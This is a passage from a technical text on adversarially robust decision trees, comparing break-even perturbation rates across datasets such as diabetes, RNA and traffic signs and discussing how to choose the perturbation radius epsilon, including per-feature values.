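in percent. The robust trees are better as soon as $q$ exceeds about 0.35 percent. The break-even point is about 2 percent for sandals against sneakers, 18 percent for the RNA data, 19 percent for diabetes and 57 percent for the traffic signs. On the breast-cancer data the robust trees have the same ordinary error, so they cost nothing. A spam filter faces deliberate changes all the time and could easily pass most of these thresholds. A hospital whose measurements are rarely off by the worst possible amount probably wouldn't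 pass the one for diabetes.

Part of the loss is unavoidable if training points of different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If no such pairs exist, a large enough tree can be robustly correct on every training point, and any loss of training accuracy comes from the size of the model or the way it was trained. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves fewer conflicting pairs, so it is better to choose an $\varepsilon$ no larger than the application needs. Chen and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon$ can also differ from feature to feature. A lender could allow for large changes in self-reported income and none in a credit history taken directly from the registry. The trees could then place thresholds on the credit history wherever they are most accurate.
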